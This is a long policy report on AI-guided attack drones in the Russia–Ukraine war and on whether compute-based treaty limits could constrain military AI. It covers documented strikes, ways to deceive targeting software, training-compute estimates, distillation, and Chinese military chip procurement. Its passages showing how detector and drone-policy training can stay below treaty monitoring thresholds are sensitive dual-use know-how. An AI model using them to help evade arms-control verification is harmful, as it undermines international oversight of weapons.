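The V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft from the American company Shield AI, provides a clearer example of navigation software in combat. Its Hivemind software combines camera images with readings from motion sensors to estimate the aircraft's position and speed when satellite navigation fails. In late 2024, after a test against seven powerful jammers, Ukrainian forces launched a V-BAT from about 40 km behind the front and flew it 95 km into contested territory. It located a battery of Buk anti-aircraft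 missiles and sent back the coordinates, which Ukrainian forces used for a successful rocket strike. This account comes from Shield AI, whose engineers supported the mission, and a single success is little evidence of the aircraft's reliability.

### Russian lock-on: the Lancet and the Molniya

Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. The Lancet-3 received automatic lock-on in 2023, but in footage from January 2024, one locks on to an armoured vehicle, turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

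The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, has since claimed large improvements, including hits on fast Ukrainian naval drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such a strike thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. However, a Lancet operator described an extra function called "Ira" that takes over during the final approach. Some form of automatic guidance therefore probably exists, but it is unclear how often operators use it or how well it works.

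The Molniya is a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers first built it in garages, and the state later paid for mass production. It cost about $300 at first, against roughly $50,000 for a Lancet, though versions with better optics and a satellite link cost about $5,000. CSIS found that all the mass-produced versions have basic terminal guidance. After the operator locks on to a target, the software follows whatever stands out there by its contrast and movement, and the drone continues its attack even if the link fails.

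This software does not identify the object it follows. It would follow a tractor just as it would a tank, so the operator's choice of target matters a lot.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U, the small attack drone with a Jetson computer described earlier, went further. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, according to CSIS, so nobody could have been piloting them.

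The V2U's software is better evidence that the drone selects its own targets than a missing modem is, since a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link. The V2U's computer reportedly ran a trained version of YOLOv5, an earlier relative of the detector used as an example above. CSIS concludes from the hardware, the software and the drones' behaviour that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. That seems fair, though CSIS relies on Ukrainian technical analysis for the main facts.

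Reports differ on some details. CSIS says the Jetson sits on a Leetop A603 board, but Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) names the Leetop A203 and still describes a two-way mobile link. Russia has changed the drone several times, so the two descriptions may refer to different batches.

The evidence that V2Us cooperate is weaker. Observers have seen six or seven flying together at staggered heights. When air defences hit one, the others reportedly took evasive action and then regrouped. The drones may coordinate through their coloured wing markings, but CSIS acknowledges that this is an inference it cannot confirm.

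In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision the drones made as a group. A simpler explanation is that an operator saw the vehicles on video and redirected the attack. This is hard to rule out because drones intercepted the following month still had modems. It is also difficult for anyone outside the Russian unit to know the planned route.

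### The Shahed MS001 and the S-71 missile

In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson Orin computer, a camera and a video guidance system in a new version of the Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. Militarnyi says the computer compared objects in the camera's view with stored models, either to guide the final approach or to select a target. The hardware is suitable for both, though they are very different functions.

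Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov made a much stronger claim about a Shahed variant called the MS001. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, he describes a drone with thermal vision that finds targets without coordinates and strikes "without external commands". But Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in July 2026 that full automation of the Shahed was "only a matter of time", according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). Beskrestnov would hardly have said this if the MS001 already worked as Klochkov described. The MS001 may have been an experiment that Russia did not adopt widely, or Klochkov may have overstated what it could do.

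The public evidence of AI in the S-71 Monochrome, an air-launched cruise missile, is a single component. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced on 12 August that specialists had identified a Jetson Orin in the missile, and said this "may indicate" the use of AI. That caution is warranted because a Jetson is a general-purpose computer that can also process video or match images by older methods. Three months later, Militarnyi listed the missile among weapons "equipped with machine vision and artificial intelligence", stating the possibility as fact without any new evidence about the software.

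### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

Russia began testing a new version of the Molniya around Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, in May 2026. Before the fatal attack, Ukrainians had found wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. Early Ukrainian assessments named Russia's 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade as the main user, alongside Rubicon, an elite drone unit, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

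On 6 July about six of these drones flew towards the city without transmitting any radio signals. Operators had programmed one to fly to a particular petrol station, where onboard software was meant to find the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. According to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, the explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

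On 24 August, the public learned how the drone worked from a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The investigation drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that had examined the wreckage. Air defence commanders first suspected that no pilot was involved because the drones carried Nvidia computers but no antennas. Investigators then examined the computers, which were Jetson Orins with unencrypted memory. They found the terrain images that the drone used to stay on course, and code that listed the kinds of object it had been trained to attack, including propane tanks.

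Kramer's team confirmed part of this independently. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. The company does not sell the modules in Russia but said that resellers offer them widely. Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Readers have to rely on Ukrainian officials for the account of that drone and of the contents of the memory.

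On balance, the evidence for onboard target selection is strong. The missing antennas, radio silence, stored terrain images and list of target types all support it, and several drones carried similar equipment. Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module was the strongest evidence of Russian experiments with such weapons. The code is arguably better evidence, because it shows what the module was for.

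What the software was doing in the last seconds is less certain. A list of target types shows what the drone could have selected, but not what it had selected when it hit the wall. This is presumably why Kramer writes that the tanks were "most likely" the target.

The software also had a fairly easy task, because a petrol station does not move and the operators had already given the drone its location. Recognising a large tank at a known site is much simpler than searching a battlefield for a hidden vehicle. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". In this attack, people chose the place, and the software seems to have chosen the final aim point instead of a pilot.

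The three people died because the drone hit a building on the way to its target, not because the software mistook them for one. A pilot watching the video might have steered around the building, or might have crashed too. Better obstacle avoidance might have prevented these deaths, but better target recognition would not have. People made the larger decision to attack a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials said that Russia had also aimed its test flights at fuel pumps and military recruitment centres. Kramer writes that it is unclear why Russia chose these targets.

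Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. CSIS had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties, but investigators knew much more about the Molniya, largely because its computer was unencrypted.

### Ukrainian drones that select targets

Ukraine has tested similar weapons. The earliest reported deaths come from a trial near Bakhmut in about 2024. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), citing a New Scientist report, says a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they found, and killed two Russian soldiers. It qualifies this with "if true" and describes the test as a one-off. The public evidence is weaker than for the Molniya because it is a manufacturer's statement about its own product.

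In May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up said its GOGOL-M, a large "mothership" drone that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km, had completed its first autonomous missions against Russian targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, said such a mothership could find and strike aircraft and air defences by itself. The Institute for the Study of War said its effectiveness and autonomy were unclear because it was still in testing.

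By early 2026 some developers had acknowledged that their systems could attack soldiers without human input, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said in July that Ukraine was testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks.

In a widely publicised attack in December 2024, Ukraine used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, and no infantry, against Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. This was not an example of onboard AI in combat, because people controlled all of the machines remotely, according to CSIS.

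### Had the AI revolution arrived?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, and it thought both would need more time, testing and money to do so. The Institute counted a drone as AI only if it could identify and select targets by itself and adapt to what happened. It classed a drone that follows a target chosen by a pilot as using machine learning.

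The available numbers show how much depends on that definition.

| Drones | Reported number | What the onboard software does |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with AI features | 10,000 on order in 2024, out of nearly 2 million drones | Mostly recognises or follows targets that a pilot confirms |
| Russian Lancet | About 400 launches in September 2025 | Probably helps with the final approach |
| Russian Molniya-2 | About 2,200 launches in September 2025 | Follows a target that the operator has locked on to |
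| Russian V2U | 30–50 launches a day in spring 2025 | Reportedly selects targets |
| Russian Molniya near Zaporizhzhia | Up to 10 launches a day in mid-2026 | Selects an aim point in the AI version, but the count may include ordinary drones |

Simple lock-on has reached a large scale. Within months of the Institute's assessment, Russia was launching thousands of Molniyas a month with terminal guidance as standard. Launch counts don't show how often operators used the guidance or how many drones hit anything.

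Drones that select their own targets are harder to count. The V2U figure comes from the Institute's own assessment, which described the flights as tests in groups of two to six. At that rate, Russia would have launched 900 to 1,500 V2Us in a month, at least twice the number of Lancets it launched in September. That is a lot for a test programme, so either the rate did not last or Russia was already using the V2U more routinely than the word "test" suggests.

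Part of the Institute's judgement is now out of date. In 2025 it wrote that drones with machine vision could not tell targets apart and still relied on people to do it. The Molniya's software was trained to recognise particular kinds of object, and it ran on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The Institute also expected Russia to need an elaborate cloud system to collect front-line data before its drones could distinguish targets reliably. Russia started combat trials without waiting for such a system to mature, but a drone flew into a wall, so the Institute's doubt about reliability is still fair.

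Other parts of the Institute's forecast have held up. It predicted that AI drones would first perform specific tasks against certain types of target, which describes the Molniya trials well. It also doubted that they would soon replace ordinary FPV drones, which are cheaper and easier to adapt. Large coordinated swarms have not appeared either. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted them since 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that Russia has fielded the company's system, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm that they had encountered a swarm.

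### Countermeasures

Jamming a drone's control link achieves little once its software has locked on to a target, and nothing if the drone has no such link. Radio silence also defeats detectors that pick up a drone's control or video signal, so defenders have to find the drone by radar, sound or sight. Ukraine's ePPO phone app already lets verified users who see a drone or missile report it by pressing a button. The report appears on air defence officers' maps within two to seven seconds, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister cited by CSIS. The app has about 200,000 active users.

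Silent drones can still be shot down, and Ukrainian forces have downed AI-guided Molniyas, Euromaidan Press reports. The Molniya is light and simply built, so it may be easier to hit than to notice in time. Software can also help defenders. CSIS found that automatic target recognition greatly improves the precision of gun turrets, which can be mounted on trucks or ground robots.

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use inflatable tanks, fake artillery and camouflage to deceive target-recognition software. CSIS describes these as one of the most pressing problems for target recognition, but also says that AI can see through decoys that fool people. Both may be true at different times, because a model trained on pictures of last month's decoys may spot them easily and then fail on a new design. Ukrainian engineers therefore retrain their models often on recent footage, and the side that adapts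 faster gains a temporary advantage.

The best way to deceive a drone depends on its software. An ordinary Molniya follows contrast and movement, so a fake tank helps only if it fools the operator. After lock-on, it should be more useful to block the drone's view with smoke, trees or a building, or to put something more conspicuous beside the target. Changing the target's outline might fool a drone that looks for particular kinds of object. Fog, rain, snow and darkness can hinder both types, and dense city streets confuse even good sensors.

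Captured software makes deception easier. Once Ukrainian investigators could read the Molniya's target types and terrain images, they knew what to disguise and which landmarks the drone used to navigate. Encryption would have prevented this. Ukrainian companies encrypt their own modules for that reason, as an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks.

Fibre-optic cable is an alternative to onboard AI for overcoming jamming. A drone that unreels a thin glass fibre behind it keeps a clear video link to its pilot and emits no radio signal. The Russian and Ukrainian armies turned to fibre-optic drones in 2024 and early 2025, while they were still having trouble with machine vision, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The cable adds weight and limits range, but the pilot can see the target until impact and can call off the attack. Russia's army has gone furthest with self-targeting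 drones, but Beskrestnov told Euromaidan Press that it is now also testing a fibre-optic Molniya, which keeps a human pilot.

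## Does a field model still need a data centre to build it?

A team can train a vehicle detector for a drone in just over an hour on one H100, or overnight on a gaming graphics card. Training a drone to race or chase in a simulator takes between an hour and a couple of days on similar hardware. Small language models are the exception, because training one from scratch takes thousands to millions of times as much computation as training a detector. A limit on training could therefore affect them, at least for a few years.

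Whether a Verifier can watch for large training runs instead of inspecting drones therefore depends on the kind of model.

### Detectors and trackers

YOLOv8s, the detector in the earlier example, takes about 29 billion operations to process an image and roughly three times as many, or 90 billion, to learn from one. Training it on 100,000 images, with 100 passes through the set, takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations (FLOP). An H100 is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and at a fifth of that speed it would finish in about an hour and a quarter. An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, would take four to eight hours. Simple trackers that follow contrast and movement need no training.

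*I-YOLOv11n* describes a detector for small objects in drone images. Its developers trained it on a workstation with a single RTX 4090, then ran it on a Jetson Xavier NX, an older onboard module.

These numbers are far below any limit a treaty is likely to set. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. Training a detector takes about a ten-thousandth of the computing at which monitoring would start.

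The answer is the same under more demanding assumptions. Training on full 3,840 × 2,160 frames takes about 20 times as much arithmetic, and a careful team might train 100 versions before choosing one. Even if inspectors counted all 100 together, the total would be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the monitoring level. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft would allow in one place outside a monitored site, would train all 100 in a week.

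A treaty could set a lower limit, but one low enough to cover training a single detector would also have to cover a gaming computer left on overnight. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They also say the treaty's definition of AI should exclude obviously safe systems such as image recognition, and a drone's targeting model is an image recognition system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a training run as "sometimes a proxy for risk". Size may be a reasonable proxy for general-purpose models, but a detector is dangerous mostly because of the warhead it steers.

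### Battlefield data and retraining

Good training images are harder to get than computing power. If a person needs a minute to draw and check the boxes on one image, 100,000 images take almost 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. Renting an H100 for the hour costs a few dollars.

Ukraine had to build its data from scratch. CSIS reports that in 2022 no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage. Volunteers who later became the Avengers team in the defence ministry's Delta project started by labelling footage from fixed cameras along main roads and training models to recognise Russian vehicles. Those models became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine, because few vehicles drove past the cameras any more. Drone footage showed vehicles from different angles and at different sizes, so the team needed new data.

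The Avengers team then wrote labelling rules that cover details such as resolution and season, and volunteers and private companies helped label a "universal military data set". The team keeps a separate set of images for testing, which for a particular Russian tank includes pictures of it in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its camera and flying height, and train on it inside the ministry's protected system without seeing the sensitive parts.

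The team also found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one. This matters for chip controls because an army that gets better results from small models has little reason to start a large training run.

Some developers manage without the ministry's data. ZIR's maker trained its software on open-source data, and other companies use pictures from social media or their own missions. Simulated images can help too. Kushnikov's remark that the Zaporizhzhia Molniya had trained "in virtual reality" suggests that Russia used such images.

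Developers also need new data regularly because armies keep changing their decoys and equipment. Zvook, for example, is a network of microphones that covers about 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train a model to recognise it, and then updates all the stations remotely. The training probably takes only hours, so a faster computer would save little time.

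Frequent retraining does not take much computing power either. If an army retrained 1,000 specialised detectors every week, and each took an hour and a quarter on one H100, about eight H100s could do all of it. That is half the number that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. The army would still need central servers to store and sort its video, as Ukraine does with Delta, but those servers would not need many accelerators.

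A lack of training data may therefore limit military detectors more than any chip control would. A state at peace could own thousands of H100s and still lack pictures of its enemy's newest vehicles under camouflage netting in the snow.

### Flying skills learned in simulation

A control policy is a model that turns a drone's situation into flight commands. Developers usually train one by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In a simulator, the policy receives the drone's position and speed and outputs a thrust and a rate of turn. The simulator calculates what happens next and gives a reward, for example when the drone gets closer to a target, or a penalty if it crashes. After many steps, the training program adjusts the policy to make actions that earned high rewards more likely.

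Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to teach a team of drones to catch another drone in nets. Gavin works for the French defence company Thales. The program trained the hunters and their target in turn. Once one side did well enough against every saved version of its opponent, the program saved a copy of that side and switched to the other. Half of the practice rounds used the latest opponent and half used older ones, favouring the hardest, which kept the drones from forgetting how to beat earlier tactics. The two sides practised for 10 billion steps in total, in 1,024 simulated arenas at once. Each policy has fewer than 100,000 parameters, about a hundredth as many as YOLOv8s.

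The results come only from simulations in an arena without obstacles, where the hunters always knew the target's location. A real interceptor would also need a detector and a way to estimate the target's movement.

Other teams have flown their policies on real drones. A drone called Swift raced three human champions in 2022 and was faster overall than any of them, according to *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Its developers needed only about 50 seconds of real flight to correct for differences between the simulator and the track. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced their drones against a five-time Swiss champion. In one-on-one races their drone always finished, while the champion completed 53% of the distance on average before crashing. But their drones got their positions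 from a motion-capture system, which would not be available on a battlefield. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a racing drone that needs no outside help. Its policy takes camera images as input and runs on a Jetson Orin NX.

Three more papers give training times for related skills. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers one drone chasing another, *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) covers racing on unfamiliar tracks, and *HyperDrone* (2026) covers a drone that learns to turn towards a target using a camera.

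| Skill | Published | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing human champions (Swift) | 2023 | One RTX 3090 | 50 minutes |
| Racing by camera, with no outside help | October 2025 | Part of one A100 | About 50 hours |
| One drone chasing another | March 2026 | One RTX 4090 | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Racing several opponents | May 2026 | One RTX 4090 | About 27 hours |
| Racing on unfamiliar tracks | June 2026 | One RTX 2080 Ti | 2 hours, or 18 with a camera |
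| A team catching a drone in nets | July 2026 | One RTX 4090 | About 5.5 hours |
| Turning towards a target by camera | October 2026 | One RTX 5090 | About 4 hours |

The A100 is a data-centre accelerator, and the others are consumer graphics cards. Even if the whole A100 had run at full rated speed for 50 hours, it would have done about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, under 1% of the level at which monitoring would start. The consumer cards can be old or cheap. The RTX 2080 Ti dates from 2018, and *HyperDrone* reports that an RTX 3060, a modest gaming card, can do the RTX 5090's job in 15 hours.

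Researchers can now train simple skills in seconds. *Crazyflow* (2026) describes a simulator that can train a policy to hold a drone's position in 12 seconds. In one test, the researchers threw a drone into the air and only then began to train the policy that would stabilise it. The training took half a second, and in 17 of 20 attempts the drone recovered before it hit the ground.

Training swarms could take more computing, because a realistic simulator has to calculate more collisions with each added drone. In *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, Mednikov and Gal (2026) avoided this for teams of 3 to 18 drones by training them in a crude simulator that treats each drone as a point, corrected with data from short flights by a single drone in a realistic simulator. Their policies beat those trained entirely in the realistic simulator in 22 of 24 comparisons, but did slightly worse than policies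 that received extra training there. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), four simulated drones learned on one RTX 4090 to follow a leader past obstacles without communicating, which would be useful under jamming.

It is less clear what computing is used to train AI for air combat. In May and June 2025, an AI pilot called Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in mock long-range combat against another Gripen, with a safety pilot on board. Its developer, Helsing (2025), says Centaur trains "at massive scale" and can gain decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours, but does not say what hardware it uses. A Helsing vice president said it gains about 50 pilot-years in a few hours, according to European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025).

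Fifty years of non-stop flight at ten decisions a second would be 16 billion steps, only 1.6 times as many as Gavin and Bronz used on one gaming card. Simulating aircraft, radar and missiles takes more computation per step, so Helsing may well have used a data centre. But to reach 10²² FLOP in 24 hours, it would have needed about 120 H100s at full rated speed, or several hundred at a realistic speed.

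Other groups can start with free tools. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) provides software for training air combat policies on simulated American fighters, including the F-16 and F-22. Tan works at China's Air Force Engineering University. A policy trained only on the F-16 won 45.5% of its fights in four other aircraft, so the software is a research tool and does not supply a finished AI pilot. But because the software has been released, a treaty could not keep the training method secret.

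### How distillation works

Language models need far more training because they have to learn about the world in general. Distillation lets a small model, the student, learn much of this from a large one, the teacher.

A developer first collects prompts, such as photographs with the question "What vehicle is this?" For each prompt, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next word. For our truck half under some trees, it might assign 70% to "truck", 25% to "bus" and 5% to "tractor". An ordinary label would be just "truck". The teacher's probabilities also show that this truck looks a bit like a bus, so the student learns more from each picture.

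The student answers the same prompt, and the program measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. A common measure adds up p × ln(p/q) over all the words, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. If the student starts with 40%, 40% and 20%, the gap is about 0.20. The program adjusts the student's parameters to shrink the gap, which falls below 0.01 when the student reaches 65%, 28% and 7%. The program repeats this for each word of the answer and for millions of prompts.

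Developers who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on its written answers instead. They can also have the student write an answer and the teacher score each word, so the student is corrected on the mistakes it tends to make. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 300-million-parameter model that learned from several teachers in this way. Its developers then trained it with rounded parameters so it would work well after quantisation. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) calls compression and the transfer of knowledge from larger models the dominant ways to train small ones.

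The student model cannot retain all of the teacher model's abilities, but a drone does not need most of them. An army could distil only the ability to describe vehicles, roads and buildings.

The teacher model still had to be trained in a data centre. Controls on that training can therefore indirectly limit the student model, but only if the army doesn't already have a good teacher.

### Training compute of small language models

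Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. The table applies this rule to developers' published token counts and excludes the compute used for any teacher model.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 2026 | 0.3 billion | 4.1 trillion | 7 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Gemma 3 270M | 2025 | 0.27 billion | 6 trillion | 1 × 10²² |
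| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

The limits in Scher and colleagues' draft would affect most of these models. The draft would ban training a new Qwen3 8B. A state could train a new Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text, but it would have to give inspectors the training code and supervised access to the data. The inspectors might then notice that the data was full of drone footage. MNN-Pocket would need no approval, and sixteen H100s could train it in under six days.

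Adapting an existing model takes much less computing. Training Gemma 3 4B on three passes through 100,000 drone images, at about 1,000 tokens each, would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the monitoring level. The ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP would hardly matter for a model this small, because Google used that much computing to train it originally.

### Models that are already public

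Anyone can download the models in the table whose developers have released the parameters, and governments cannot use a later treaty to take the copies back. Many of these models run on modest hardware. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (2026) tested versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Granite 4 on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer from 2019. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using models like these, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

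An army could also use a large public model's output to train a small model. DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB of memory at 8 bits each, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, which is enough to hold them. An army could run DeepSeek-V3 on unmonitored hardware, generate a million answers of 500 tokens each, and train a 4-billion-parameter model on them. This would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, mostly to generate the answers. That step might not count towards the limit, because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters.

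Public models have gaps. They were probably trained on little recent footage from the front, and a student model seldom gains knowledge its teacher lacks. An army would have to fill those gaps with its own data, as it does for detectors.

A treaty on training would therefore not usefully limit detectors or drone control policies like those in the table, now or later. It could delay new general-purpose models that are better than the public ones, but only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a state could then train it without approval. A single invention could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may by itself have been equivalent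 to about two years of progress. The draft would restrict research into more efficient training partly for this reason, and the delay could last longer if the restriction worked.

Four years might matter a lot for the large models that armies, including China's, are adopting for staff work. It would matter less for attack drones, since their software, where investigators have publicly described it, relies on detection, tracking and image matching.

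## Does military advantage come from onboard chips or from larger computers?

Onboard chips and larger computers give an army different advantages. A chip in a drone raises the chance that the drone hits its target. Larger computers help staff find targets, plan attacks and break into networks. The US and Chinese armed forces are both trying to get more of these computers. Analysts disagree about how much either kind helps to win a war. In 2026 the United States used AI to help strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, but it still had not won the war nearly nine months after it began.

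### Which tasks fit on which computer

Where a model can run depends mostly on how long the user can wait, whether a link will be available, and how large a model the task needs. A truck at 60 km/h covers 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second and 17 metres in a second, so a drone that steers by a picture one second old will miss the truck unless its software predicts the movement well. An officer choosing next week's targets can let a computer run all night.

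The delays and model sizes in the table are rough estimates.

| Task | Acceptable delay | Link | Software | Smallest suitable computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | About 0.1 seconds | Often jammed | Detector or tracker with about 10 million parameters | Onboard chip |
| Navigation without satellites | About 1 second | Often jammed | Image matching and a stored map | Onboard chip |
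| Filtering sensor data | Seconds | Enough for short messages | Small image or sound model | Onboard chip |
| Combining a brigade's drone feeds and assigning targets | Seconds to minutes | Local radio or cable | Many detectors and a mid-sized language model | Field server |
| Merging intelligence for a whole theatre of war | Minutes to hours | Satellite or fibre | Many kinds of model and very large stores of data | Data centre |
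| Campaign planning | Hours to weeks | Satellite or fibre | Large language models and simulated battles | Data centre |
| Preparing cyber operations | Days to months | Internet | Large language models working as agents | Data centre |
| Weapons design and large simulations | Days to years | None needed at the front | Physics simulations | Data centre |

Recognising objects in video is a fairly small part of the work of merging intelligence. At a fifth of its rated speed, one H100 can run the small detector from the earlier examples on about 90 high-definition feeds at 30 frames a second. A thousand feeds would need about 11 H100s, which fit in two servers. The rest of the work is harder to move out of a data centre, because the computer must store months of footage, compare it with satellite images and intercepted messages, and answer questions from thousands of people at once.

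Field servers can also take over some work now done in data centres. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kW, which a generator on a trailer can supply, and they have enough memory for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3. A headquarters in a shipping container could therefore keep planning with a good language model after losing its link to the rear.

Large simulations cannot run on drones or vehicles. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has more than 44,000 accelerators and needs about 30 megawatts. Such a machine also doesn't need to be near the fighting, because the engineers who use it can wait days for a result.

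### What the Chinese military asks for

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), invites companies to bid on many of its smaller purchases through public notices called tenders. These tenders are the best public evidence of what computing the PLA wants.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. But these contracts are weak evidence of demand for data centres, because some of the 97 chips may have gone into devices. Two of the four main designers, Xilinx and Microsemi, are best known for FPGAs, the programmable chips common in radar and radio equipment.

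Later tenders provide much more information. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines requests from 2023 and 2024, drawing on a set of more than 9,000. Many were for software to combine information from different sensors or help commanders make decisions. One requested system would control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Another would use large models to search news and government sources and follow world events. The PLA also wanted a library of material for making deepfakes in at least ten languages, and AI to test the strength of encryption methods.

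Some of this work, such as the search for American submarines, needs large computers. To detect a submarine, software first needs a baseline for the sea's normal sound, which depends on temperature, salinity and currents. Probasco and colleagues found that such projects needed so much data and computation that some tenders included specific requests for storage and computing resources. Other requests were for software that would have to run on the weapon, including software to help torpedoes home in on a target and missiles tell targets from background clutter.

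In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to use with two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, according to an April 2026 article by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project. The laboratory was researching how objects appear to infrared sensors and in the electromagnetic spectrum, which could help engineers hide a vehicle or design a missile's seeker. With 16-bit numbers, the two models together take up about 200 GB, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, so the laboratory probably wanted to do more than run one copy of each. Sixteen is also the largest number of H100s that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored in one place.

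The Emerging Technology Observatory article also describes requests to use DeepSeek models for translation, propaganda and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a training system for cyber operations that could work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack". Another unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or about 1,100 processor cores running for a year, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 accelerators. DeepSeek is popular with many PLA units. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents that specified its models in the six months to October 2025.

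WireScreen, a company that tracks Chinese businesses, made a wider search in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), covering more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific accelerator model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 (a slower version for China) in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 linked computers at the National University of Defense Technology. If each computer held eight accelerators, a common layout, the cluster would have about 3,800.

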